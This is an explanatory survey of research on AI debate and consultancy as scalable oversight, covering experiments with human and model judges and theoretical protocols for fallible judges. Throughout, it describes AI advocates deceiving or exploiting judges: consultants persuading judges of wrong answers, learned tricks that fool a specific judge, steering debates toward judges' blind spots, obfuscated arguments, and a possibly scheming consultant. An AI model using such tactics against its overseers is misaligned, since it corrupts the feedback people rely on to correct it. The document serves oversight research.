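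Lawyers are also about as capable as the judges they address, and both have the same legal training to draw on. None of the experiments with law students tested the wide gap in ability that scalable oversight must handle. Suttle and Lillis used judges that were sometimes weaker than the advocates, but they had no right answers against which to measure the harm.

Juries also have a protection that a frozen judge lacks, because a trial lawyer faces a new jury in each case and has little chance to learn its particular blind spots.

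## One advocate or two before an exploitable judge

AI debates lack many of a court's safeguards, but they do have a second advocate. To see what difference this makes, consider a consultancy, which has only one advocate. Suppose its judge accepts a plainly argued true answer 70 per cent of the time and a plainly argued false one 30 per cent of the time. The consultant then finds a trick, such as a confident tone, that adds 25 percentage points to both figures. The judge now accepts 95 per cent of true answers and 55 per cent of false ones, and there is no opponent to reduce the consultant's gain.

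In a debate before the same judge, the trick would cancel out once both sides had learned it, as in the payoff model. An opponent can instead expose a trick by quoting the sentence the first speaker left out or by pointing to a false step. That helps only if the judge can follow the correction, because otherwise the judge just has two conflicting claims.

### People arguing about stories

Early experiments with one or two turns of human debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then got a positive result with longer, more flexible debates. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its undergraduate debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories and judge one another's arguments. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. A consultant, who argued alone, had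 twice a debater's word limit, so the judge could get the same amount of text per round in both formats.

Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time.

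When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debate and 80 per cent in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges in consultancy, where they were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74 per cent when it defended the right one. An opponent has little to correct if a lone advocate can't exploit the judge.

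### More persuasive debaters and consultants

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the advocates on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. To imitate the effect of training, they had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, without access to the story, rated most convincing. The table shows how often judges were right when GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument.

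| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The extra persuasiveness helped right answers more than wrong ones in debate, while the reverse was true in consultancy. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made their models good at defending right answers, so the models had more to gain from practising on wrong ones.

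The trend in debate was weaker when the model choosing among the draft arguments was not the same as the judge. Kenton and colleagues later found that stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only modestly across a wider range of tasks, with no clear trend on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

The AI judge's 54 per cent accuracy in consultancy is only slightly above chance, partly because of the design. If the consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is 50 per cent plus half of J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. A judge who always agrees with the consultant therefore scores 50 per cent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge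 Accuracy*, note that the GPT-4 Turbo judge in the earlier experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time. Even if such a judge accepted every right answer, it would also accept over 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so its accuracy would be below 60 per cent.

If the consultant chooses its own answer instead, a judge who always agrees is right as often as the consultant is. The assigned version is harsh because it doesn't count how often the consultant would choose correctly on its own. But it does measure J, which determines whether training on the verdicts will favour true answers.

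*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues for letting the consultant choose its answer, even if it may be scheming (hiding its real aims from its supervisors), provided developers train it to produce the most convincing answers and justifications it can. Such a consultant will choose the truth only if the judge finds the truth most convincing. Khan replied that this may be the case in a debate, but that nothing guarantees it in consultancy. A non-expert who read only a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational might accept it, and might equally accept a plausible argument that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two arguments and can choose only one.

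Kenton and colleagues compared both kinds of consultancy with debate on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the advocate and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy on every task, but they warn that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Compared with a judge that answered without help, debate clearly improved accuracy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Otherwise it gave small gains or none, and it reduced accuracy on text questions when the judge was as strong as the debaters.

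In open consultancy, where the consultant could choose which answer to defend, it picked the right one on 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden text, 84 per cent of the other text questions and 71 per cent of those with images. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in a debate where one side chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. But judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the debates, they rejected many more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones.

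The better average in open consultancy therefore reflects how often the model was right. With J close to zero, the judge's verdicts would be a poor reward signal.

### Training debaters and consultants

Earlier researchers had mostly prompted models or selected among their outputs. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a small Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about the same kind of stories. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in its side. They trained a consultant in the same way. The judge was a frozen version of GPT-4 Turbo. They had first fine-tuned it on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time.

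Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the debaters were not rewarded for helping the judge to be right. Their win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31 to 67 per cent. Training also increased the share of answers the judge accepted from consultants, who argued without an opponent, from 36 per cent to about half, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

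By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96 per cent more quoted words than at the start. The consultant quoted less, though this trend was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used as a judge in training. Its verdicts tracked the debaters' progress almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but the consultants' progress only loosely (0.51). The consultant had probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge it was trained with. Each correlation covers successive versions from only one training process, so the difference is suggestive.

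They also tested what the opponent contributes by having their trained consultants argue for both answers. The judge was right 68 per cent of the time after hearing one consultant. Accuracy rose to 72 per cent when the researchers averaged separate verdicts on the two consultants, and to 75 per cent when the judge read both cases side by side. In debate it was 77 per cent. Most of debate's 9-point advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both cases. At most 2 points came from the debaters' replies to each other and from the difference between their training and the consultants'. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those in two-round debates.

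### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), a proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether it agrees, so neither is assigned a side. The judge, who can see the same problem, decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution alone. The problems are 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

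The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that are right with the share of cases of that kind that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so a judge who always agrees scores poorly. If 61 per cent of solutions are correct, accepting them all gives an accuracy of 61 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

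The table gives the macro-F1 for each pairing of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, according to another AI model that classified a selection of transcripts with correct verdicts.

| Debater, judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
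| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gains came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. These errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all cases, while rejections of correct solutions hardly changed.

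In the experiment, debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion like a witness's testimony. Because both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough by itself.

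In one failure, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99 per cent confidence.

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. Under the original instructions, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own. Removing these instructions for the larger Qwen pairing raised the consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 but barely moved the debate score, which cut the gain from 14 points to about 7. In a separate test with the original instructions, replacing the judge with the debaters' own model reduced the gain to 3.3 points.

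A single critique produced most of the gain. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Adding a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another solution, did not reliably help. It made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the smaller one. The judge needed someone to examine the solution, and more advocacy did not provide that. These tests do not show whether rebuttals matter in training, where a debater might learn to avoid claims that its opponent can refute.

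### When a defence makes the judge worse

An updated account from June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics. The judge now scored higher with debate than with consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The mathematics scores, again in macro-F1, also show how much harm a lone advocate can do.

| Debater, judge | Solution alone | Solution and its defence | Full debate |
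|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after the proposer defended its solution than when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the one-sided defence led judges to agree with wrong solutions. The critic undid some or all of this harm, but only the first pairing did better in debate than with no argument at all. Debate can therefore outperform consultancy simply because the opponent repairs damage the advocate did.

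In their June account, Elasky and colleagues are also less confident that judges check the critic. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was often "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, but the questions that fool a critic are probably harder, which may explain part of the drop. The high rates of checking in the earlier table cover only correct verdicts, so they do not rule out rubber-stamping.

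A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often, so debate might look better merely because it makes judges agree less. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures. In the three pairings that had gained on puzzles and code, debate raised plain accuracy by 8 to 11 points and balanced accuracy (50 per cent plus half of J) by 13 to 14 points, so those judges had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

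The same commenter argued that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and the researchers accepted this. Their experiments measure the value of a second opinion from a model not trained to win. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge might learn to invent objections, and a judge who accepts its opinion without checking would then be easy to exploit.

### Missing evidence, misreading and position

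An opponent is most useful against errors caused by what the judge has not heard. For both studies of debates about stories, the table shows the percentage of human judges' wrong verdicts that involved each cause. A verdict could have several causes, and a dash means the researchers did not record that cause for that format.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Debate |
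|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Judge missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Advocate for the right answer used evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Advocate for the right answer failed to answer the opponent | 0 | 21 | – | 26 |

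The main problem in consultancy was omission. An opponent with access to the same story can correct omissions and challenge false claims that a judge would accept from a lone consultant. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest side failed to use a decisive quotation that was available. Michael and colleagues hope that more skilled debaters will make fewer such mistakes, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters will improve too. Their percentages are based on only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format.

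An opponent can do much less if the judge has the relevant facts but misreads them. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The Qwen judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed, because it had imagined a bug that the line above made impossible.

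Adding a second advocate also doesn't remove the judge's biases about length and position. Khan and colleagues found that debaters had higher ratings with an AI judge when they wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100, so even an honest debater has a reason to pad its speeches. With two speakers, the judge can also favor one because of the order in which they appear, and Kenton and colleagues found more position bias in debate than in their other formats.

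Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and had AI judges read every debate in both orders, so their accuracy figures were measured with these two biases already reduced. When the proposer and critic spoke at the same time, Elasky and colleagues always showed the judge the critic's speech second. Some of the judge's apparent trust in the critic may therefore have been a preference for whichever speech came last.

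## How large a share of wrong judgements a protocol can survive

When a judge misreads the decisive fact, an opponent can do little to help, so a workable protocol has to tolerate some wrong judgements. In 2019, Kovařík and Carey left open how gradually debate fails as the judge departs from the ideal. Theorists have since asked what share of the judge's answers can be wrong before a false claim wins.

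### A limit on the judge's errors

The theory starts from a procedure that breaks a hard question into a great many small ones, puts each to the human judge and combines the answers. This would give a safe answer, but the judge would have to answer too many questions for it to be practical. Debate is a way to reach the same result without asking all of them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the judge as an oracle whose answers may vary each time it is asked. To be safe with an imperfect judge, the procedure would have to average out random errors by repeating questions and avoid systematic errors by asking different ones. Irving thinks this is a lot to expect. A more realistic starting point is a procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or only random ones, but is not safe with the judge developers actually have.

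Irving then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1 per cent, the judge may be wrong on up to 1,000 of them. Irving hopes developers can deal with errors in known places by other means.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob first marks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium only if she has an argument that is robust to errors in an ε-fraction of the answers.

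Bob may rewrite a limited set of the judge's answers. If the judge's mistakes fit within his allowance, he can mark exactly the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers, so a false claim can no longer win because of those mistakes.

In the prime-counting debate, the judge mistakes 49, 77 and 91 for primes, and Bob may change the judge's answers for up to three of the 98 numbers from 2 to 99. If Alice claims that there are at least 26 primes below 100, the judge's answers support her because they add up to 28. Bob corrects the three mistakes, the total falls to the true count of 25, and Alice loses, as she should. If she claims at least 20 primes, she wins whichever answers Bob changes.

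Bob can also use his allowance dishonestly. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, he can strike out three real primes and reduce the count to 22. Alice then loses, although her claim that there are at least 25 is true. The allowance therefore makes the protocol more sound but less complete.

A full list of Bob's marked questions could be too long to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the players have seen the question under debate. Whenever a question for the judge comes up, Cliff decides whether to reject the judge's answer. The protocol resets him to the saved state each time, so he cannot change his policy in response to the debate. To check that Cliff stays within the allowance, the protocol draws random questions from μ and counts how many he rejects. Alice and Bob then debate, knowing what Cliff will do.

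The difficulty is that Cliff has to work out a great deal before Alice makes her argument. Irving suggests building Cliff gradually as the debate moves from larger questions to smaller ones, but does not know how. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so the protocol cannot simply divide the allowance among the branches.

It is also unclear what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as real models do, and so can account only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving expects that theorists can still prove something meaningful in this case, but is not confident. The limitation may hurt Bob more than it hurts a dishonest Alice, because she has to find only one useful mistake, while Cliff has to have anticipated it.

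### Choosing the allowance

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replies that where larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, developers can learn something about ε by comparing the judge's answers with theirs, provided they know μ, which is hard to determine. Otherwise, he suggests that developers raise Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little.

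Irving admits that the second option "isn't amazing". That option finds the largest allowance at which useful arguments still work, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate. The first option can require a lot of expert work. To be 95 per cent confident that a judge is wrong on less than 0.1 per cent of questions, developers would have to check about 3,000 random answers and find no mistakes.

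Wei Dai also worries that Bob can target his rejections at the question under debate. In Wei Dai's example, an oracle knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program, T. The answers that bear on T are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can reject every one of them. Alice then has little hope unless she can settle the matter without the oracle. Wei Dai is unsure how relevant the analogy is, and asks whether Bob really chooses his rejections after seeing the question, which he does in the snapshot version. Irving's reply deals only with how to set ε.

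The objection matters for ordinary questions too. With a million equally likely questions and an ε of 0.1 per cent, Bob can mark 1,000. If the safety of a bridge design depends on 50 judgements about steel and soil, he can overwrite them all. Developers could stop this by restricting μ to questions about bridges, since 50 judgements might then exceed the allowance. But this requires a stronger assumption about the judge, who would have to be right about 99.9 per cent of questions on bridges. Before, the judge could make many mistakes about bridges and still have a good overall average.

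### Ordinary questions and steered ones

The choice of μ also matters because debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring them.

Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary questions, all equally common, and the judge gets 10 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If trained debaters learn to make half of their debates end on one of those 10, the judge will be wrong half the time, even though the judge answers each question as accurately as before.

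If steering makes no question more than *k* times as common as before, the judge's error rate can rise to at most *k*ε. Going from 0.1 to 50 per cent therefore requires a *k* of at least 500. In the example, each of the 10 questions goes from 0.01 to 5 per cent of the total, an increase of exactly 500 times. A protocol that limited *k* would limit the error rate, but free-form argument puts no obvious limit on *k*.

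*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) focuses on how debaters can steer arguments toward the judge's blind spots. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), it shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris (2026) gives this steering as the reason in a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*

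In a recursive debate, the debaters keep dividing a claim into pieces, as in the prime-counting example. A dishonest debater needs only one piece that the judge gets wrong and a route to it that the opponent cannot block. The three researchers therefore stress worst-case robustness across all the claims that adversarial debaters can reach. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy.

Experiments usually measure the average case rather than the worst case. Carro and colleagues had people judge debates about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The judges were still wrong 42 per cent of the time, far more often than a small ε allows, even though the debaters defended assigned statements and so could not look for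 the claims on which the judges were weakest. The last questions in a recursive debate should be much easier than these, but debaters could choose them to exploit the judges.

A judge's error rate on the same question can also vary. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, points out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. A debater may therefore cause an error on a question that the judge would normally get right.

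Developers can at least always observe the steered questions by running the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural distribution. If the judge were wrong on half of the steered questions, a random sample of 10 would almost certainly include a mistake. Someone would still have to recognise it, and developers would have to repeat the check as training led the debaters to new questions.

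### The cost of asking the judge very little

Protocols that need few human judgements are attractive because human time is expensive. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. The paper assumes that the honest debater plays perfectly and that the judge reads every bit correctly.

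Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer that a circuit of *s* gates can compute, where each gate performs a simple logical operation on two bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which gate Bob chose, then three more for that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

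Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Letting the judge choose bits at random does not improve on this for the problems that matter most.

With so few queries, each answer has more effect on the verdict. Suppose a verdict depends on 20 independent answers, all of which must be right. If the judge makes random errors 1 per cent of the time, the verdict is reliable in about 82 per cent of cases (0.99²⁰). If the error rate is 5 per cent, it is reliable in only 36 per cent.

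Random errors are fairly easy to correct. If three people answer each question independently and the majority decides, an error rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent. All 20 majority answers are then right 99.4 per cent of the time, though this requires 60 individual answers instead of 20.

Systematic errors are harder to repair. In the million-gate debate, 20 of the 23 bits only identify the step to check. The judge assesses a single step, which Bob chooses. If each step were a human judgement and the judge wrongly rejected one step of Alice's honest work, Bob could point to that step and win. An error rate of one in a million would be enough to defeat a true claim, and asking the same judge again would not help.

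### Spot-checking a single prover

The alternative is to rely on many judgements, so that no small group of them decides the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do this with one prover and a verifier who makes random checks. They worry that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. One of their examples is a long legal contract written by a language model, where a person might have to read every passage carefully to produce a single training label.

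They represent checking as an *oracle circuit*, in which some gates query an oracle such as a human judge. The circuit is *ε-robust* if, on every input, its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Changing an early answer may change which questions come later, but only the answers changed directly count toward ε.

Some condition like this is necessary, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation that consults an oracle. The verifier has to check every oracle answer if the result can depend on each of them, as it does when the computation determines whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

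In the simplest protocol for robust circuits, the prover lists every question in the computation with the oracle's answer. The prover sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list, which makes it infeasible to change the list later without detection. A second cryptographic technique lets the prover show that the circuit outputs "yes" on the list without the verifier having to read it. The verifier then picks a few entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle those questions.

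If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that *k* random checks miss all the false ones is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1 per cent, 300 checks expose the prover at least 95 per cent of the time, however long the list is. If at most a fraction ε of the answers are false, robustness guarantees that they do not change the output.

The table shows the resources that three of the protocols need. *n* is the length of the input, ℓ the number of oracle gates, *D* the depth of the circuit and *d* the number of levels of questions, where the questions at each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. A larger σ makes a successful deception less likely. Õ gives the rate of growth, leaving out logarithmic factors.

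| What the protocol assumes | Provers it guards against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust circuit | Any | Õ(σ*d*/ε) | Õ(σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*)) | Õ(*dD*) |
| ε-robust circuit | Those with limited computing power | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + *n*) | O(1) |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those with limited computing power | 1 | Õ(*n*) | Õ(1) |

The first protocol needs no cryptographic assumptions, but it must check the levels of questions one by one. Without a further safeguard, the prover could choose among several slightly different lists at an earlier level to suit the answers it wants later. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum for each level at the start.

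The third protocol needs only one question because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so one random check is very likely to expose a false list. A standard technique can put a database into this form, but there is no reason to think human judgement has this form. The protocol also does not require the circuit to be robust, so it offers no protection if the oracle is wrong.

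For robust circuits, the proof establishes what the circuit would output with the actual judge, mistakes included. Robustness also implies that if the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the circuit's queries, the output is the same as it would be with a perfect judge.

The circuit determines those questions, so a prover has less influence over them than a debater who can choose which point to dispute. But a model that writes the contract can still phrase the risky clauses in whatever way the judge tends to misread. The prover also needs the answers to all the questions before it can write the list, so if the oracle is a person, the model would in practice have to predict most of those answers.

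### How demanding robustness is

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because a result that depends on a few fallible human answers means little. They suggest achieving it through redundancy, by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if all of them are sound. One changed answer can reverse the verdict, so the circuit is robust only if ε is below 0.1 per cent. Spot-checking then saves almost no work, because the verifier would have to check 950 of the 1,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false one.

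Asking five people about each passage produces 5,000 answers, but changing three answers about the same passage still reverses the verdict. That is 0.06 per cent of the answers, so the circuit now tolerates an even smaller share of badly placed errors. Repetition protects against errors scattered at random, but not against errors concentrated on one passage that most people misread. *Fractional block sensitivity* measures this fragility, roughly by counting the separate groups of answers that could each overturn a result.

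A more tolerant rule could accept the contract if at least 95 per cent of its passages were sound. A few wrong answers would then rarely matter, except for contracts close to the threshold. But the rule would also accept a contract with 50 unsound passages, and even one may make a contract dangerous.

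## How small errors grow when an argument is broken into parts

A contract is hard to check when one bad passage can ruin it. The same problem arises in *recursive debate*, where Alice keeps splitting whichever claim Bob disputes into smaller ones until the judge can decide the one that remains. Splitting works in the prime-counting debate because Bob can count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's subtotals is false. On harder questions, he may know that Alice is wrong without knowing which part of her argument is false.

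The more steps a conclusion depends on, the surer the judge has to be of each one. To be 90 per cent sure of a conclusion that depends on 100 independent steps, a judge has to be about 99.9 per cent sure of every step.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

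Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a huge product of two unknown primes. Efficient tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater could reliably tell which only if they could factor the number. The honest debater can still complain that there is an error somewhere, but the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest proof.

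Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To build an argument of this kind, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and implies their answer, then repeat the process. Eventually, they are either defending something true or have many false claims to argue from, without knowing which of their claims are false.

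Honest arguments can look much the same. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, less than half of the tree of sub-claims already contained about 30 entries. The debaters' largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was over whether a claim was about 100 or 96 per cent likely. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano think it is probably unreasonable to expect this.

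An obfuscated argument can defeat even a judge who never makes a mistake, and it is harder to catch when the judge is fallible. Suppose a dishonest argument has one false step in 1,000, and the judge gets a random 1 per cent of checks wrong. The judge will then report a fault in 1.1 per cent of checks on that argument, compared with 1.0 per cent on an honest one. The judge needs about 40,000 checks, or 40 per step, for the difference between these rates to reach two standard errors.

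Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if following random branches would expose a flaw if the conclusion were false. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, as with the million-gate circuit. Bob then picks the one step that the judge examines. The protocol is *doubly efficient* because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs much computing power, even if the dishonest debater has an unlimited amount.

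People disagree about many questions, so the main theorem treats a human judgement as a random draw, such as the opinion of a randomly chosen person. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because its methods have a clear flaw. She estimates that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

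Slight errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how sensitive the final result is to these errors. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result can change by at most about *K*δ, for some constant *K*.

In the conference version, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) contrast two ways of combining yes-or-no answers from a population. The first is to take the average, which is insensitive to small errors. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer, the expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, so *K* is 1. The second is to check whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. With the same error rate, the result is wrong 43 per cent of the time, and *K* is about 1,000.

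The number of human judgements grows with *K*², because a more sensitive argument needs more precise estimates, and making an estimate twice as precise takes four times as many samples. If *K* stays constant, the number of judgements does not depend on the length of the argument. The protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. For an argument with a million steps, *K* must be well below 1,000.

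The constants are also large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples to test Alice's estimate to within 1/600. The result describes how the required resources grow, and nobody could use these numbers in practice. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of debates, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

The protocol's other drawback is that it requires a complete argument. A programmer using it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

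### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to splitting claims but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

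Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice has no better option than to pick one at random. When it is true, as it usually is, Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Obfuscation therefore earns her very little, because her reward depends on the size of his error.

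At each level, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. At the last level, it compares his probability with the judge's verdict. Alice gains from a discrepancy only if she predicted its direction.

The stakes rise from level to level so that an honest Alice can recover from a dishonest Bob's early lies. Eventually, either Bob's numbers will conflict with each other or the judge will contradict him, and Alice's gain then exceeds all her earlier losses. With the settings in the main theorem and an error tolerance of 10 percentage points, the stakes rise 80-fold at each level.

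An honest Alice also needs a *stable* argument. In the main theorem, this means that errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims must change the probability of the conclusion by less than ε/2.

For example, suppose Bob gives each of nine true sub-claims a probability of 95 per cent instead of 100. If the conclusion needs all nine, its probability falls to 63 per cent, so the argument is unstable. Bob can understate the conclusion by 37 points and remain consistent, while Alice can show an error of only 5 points in any one sub-claim. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the sub-claims, its probability stays above 99.99 per cent.

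Stability matters only for proving true claims. Bob can match Alice on average when she argues for a false claim, even if her argument is unstable, so a lack of stable arguments makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept more false claims.

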